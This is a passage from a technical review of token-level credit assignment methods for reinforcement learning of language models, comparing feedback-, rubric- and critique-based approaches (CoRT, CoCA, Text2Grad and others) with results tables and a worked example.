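Several 2026 methods score a finished response twice, once normally and once with extra information in the prompt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback $f$ on the attempt, such as an error message from a failed program. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

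A token's value is negative if the feedback makes the token less likely. In the paper's example, the model writes a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The model is given no corrected program, but the negative values still fall on a few tokens where the code goes wrong, and the values of most other tokens stay near zero.

With Qwen3-8B, the method solved 48.8% of a set of competitive programming problems, against 41.2% for GRPO, but GRPO did not have the error messages. In a fairer comparison, on science questions and tool use, both methods were given only a right-or-wrong grade for each answer, and the new method used the model's own successful attempts as feedback. Its average accuracy was 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO did better in three of the ten combinations of model and task.

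For open-ended questions, the extra information can be a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the response. *CoRT* scores each token with and without the criteria in the prompt and turns the differences into weights. These weights spread GRPO's advantage unevenly over the response but never change its sign, so every token in a good response still gets credit. On average, *CoRT* outperformed GRPO with equal credit by 4.4 percentage points. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) adds the difference in log-probability to the advantage, so a token that the criteria make less likely can be penalized even in a good response. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to judge which tokens matter for each criterion.

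A token picked out by a criteria-based comparison is not necessarily an error. *CriPO* (2026) found that the tokens its comparison picks out in medical answers include formatting, connecting words, facts and numbers.

Marked spans can also come from written critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, match each phrase of a critique to the words it concerns and train a reward model on the result. Their method outperformed reinforcement learning with a single score on summarization, programming and question answering.

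### Testing whether location matters

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, compare several of these methods directly. Their own method starts with a separate advantage for each criterion. If response $i$ meets criterion $j$, then $z_{ij}=1$, and otherwise it is 0. Let $w_j$ be the criterion's points as a share of the most that a response can earn, and $\bar z_j$ the average of $z_{ij}$ over the group of responses. The advantage is

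$$A_{ij}=w_j\,(z_{ij}-\bar z_j)$$

Suppose the crust question has two criteria worth equal points: naming the right elements and explaining each one. Half the responses in the group meet each criterion. One response explains every element it names, but one of those elements is wrong. Its advantages are −0.25 for naming and +0.25 for explaining. GRPO adds these to get 0, so the model learns nothing from the response. Zhu and colleagues instead apply each advantage mostly to the tokens where adding that criterion to the prompt changes the model's predictions most.

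They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific questions. The table gives averages over seven tests.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 |
| GRPO with a rubric, equal credit | 60.3 |
| *CoRT* | 60.7 |
| Matching the same model with the rubric in its prompt | 50.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 64.5 |
| The same, with token weights shuffled | 53.1 |

Shuffling keeps each response's weights but moves them to random positions, which is the control that the experiments with TLCR's discriminator lacked. Shuffling lowered performance by 11.4 points and left the model worse than before training, so location clearly matters here. Compared with equal credit, the unshuffled weights gained 4.2 points and the shuffled weights lost 7.2. Diff labels are far better than random ones, but the result suggests that putting a lot of weight on the wrong tokens can be worse than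 weighting all tokens equally.

The gain over equal credit also appears on exam questions with right answers, where style matters less. It was 3.8 points on the medical exam and 2.8 on the graduate science questions. *CoRT*'s advantage over equal credit shrank to 0.4 points in this comparison, although its own experiments used other models and settings.

Training the model to match the predictions it makes with the rubric in its prompt made it worse, even though a model should answer better when it can read the rubric. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen at a single token. The first small training step changes the expected reward in proportion to the covariance, across possible tokens, between a token's reward and the log-ratio of its probabilities with and without the rubric.

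For example, suppose two correct wordings have a probability of 0.25 each and a wrong word has 0.5. Adding the rubric to the prompt changes these to 0.59, 0.01 and 0.4, which raises the chance of a correct word from 50% to 60%. But the log-ratio is about −3.2 for the second correct wording and only −0.2 for the wrong word, so the first update mostly suppresses a correct wording. A small step lowers the chance of a correct word from 50% to about 48%. Matching the new probabilities exactly would raise it to 60%, but training on many questions at once may never achieve that match. A strong preference between acceptable wordings can therefore make the trained model less accurate, even if the model that supplies the preference is more accurate.

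Hübotter and colleagues succeeded with a similar loss, perhaps because their feedback described what went wrong in a particular attempt, whereas a rubric is the same for every response.

When Zhu and colleagues used the signed log-ratio of the written token to assign credit, the average fell to 54.2. That rule gives the largest weights to tokens that the criterion makes more likely. If the response fails the criterion, those tokens get the most blame, though they are probably the least responsible for the failure.

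### Cost, omissions and taste

The sources of credit differ in how much work they require, what they do about missing content and whose preferences they pass on.

| Source of credit | Human work | Missing content | Whose taste can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff with a correction | A full correction, unless a model edits | Rewards the added words, but penalizes the original only under a special rule | The editor's |
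| Marked spans (Wu and colleagues, Gunjal and colleagues) | About the same as ranking, in Wu and colleagues' study | Needs a separate score for the whole response | The annotators' |
| Marked spans, then rewriting (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 9% more time than ranking | The rewrite can add it if someone marks a nearby span | The annotators' in choosing spans, the model's in wording |
| Opposite prompts (*T-REG*) | None beyond preference pairs | Can lower the reward where a better version would insert something | The model's |
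| Preferences turned into targets (*AlignDistil*) | Preference pairs | Can favour a token that starts the missing text | That of whoever ranked the responses |
| Feedback or criteria in the prompt | Tests, or criteria for each question | A criterion can name it, and predictions can shift where it could begin | The criteria's author's and the model's |

Correcting usually takes people the most effort, as Kreutzer and colleagues found with translations. The methods that compute credit from probabilities need no span annotation, but they depend on the model's ability to recognize its mistakes when given a hint. The entries on missing content in the last three rows follow from the formulas, and none of the experiments tested omissions separately.

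These experiments show that training can use dense credit without edits, but none compares its credit with labels from a diff on the same responses. Zhou and colleagues compared their two-prompt rewards with other token-level methods, but not with FIGA, TLCR or RLMEC. Zhu and colleagues compared ways of using a rubric, and Hübotter and colleagues compared their method with GRPO. CH-Wang and colleagues had both marks and edits, but gave neither extra weight.

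Wu and colleagues' data would allow the missing comparison between marked errors and edits. Their workers marked the errors in each answer and also wrote a corrected version. Researchers could train one model with penalties on the marked words and another with penalties on the words that the same worker changed. Since the same person supplied both sets of labels, differences in taste between annotators could not explain a difference between the models.
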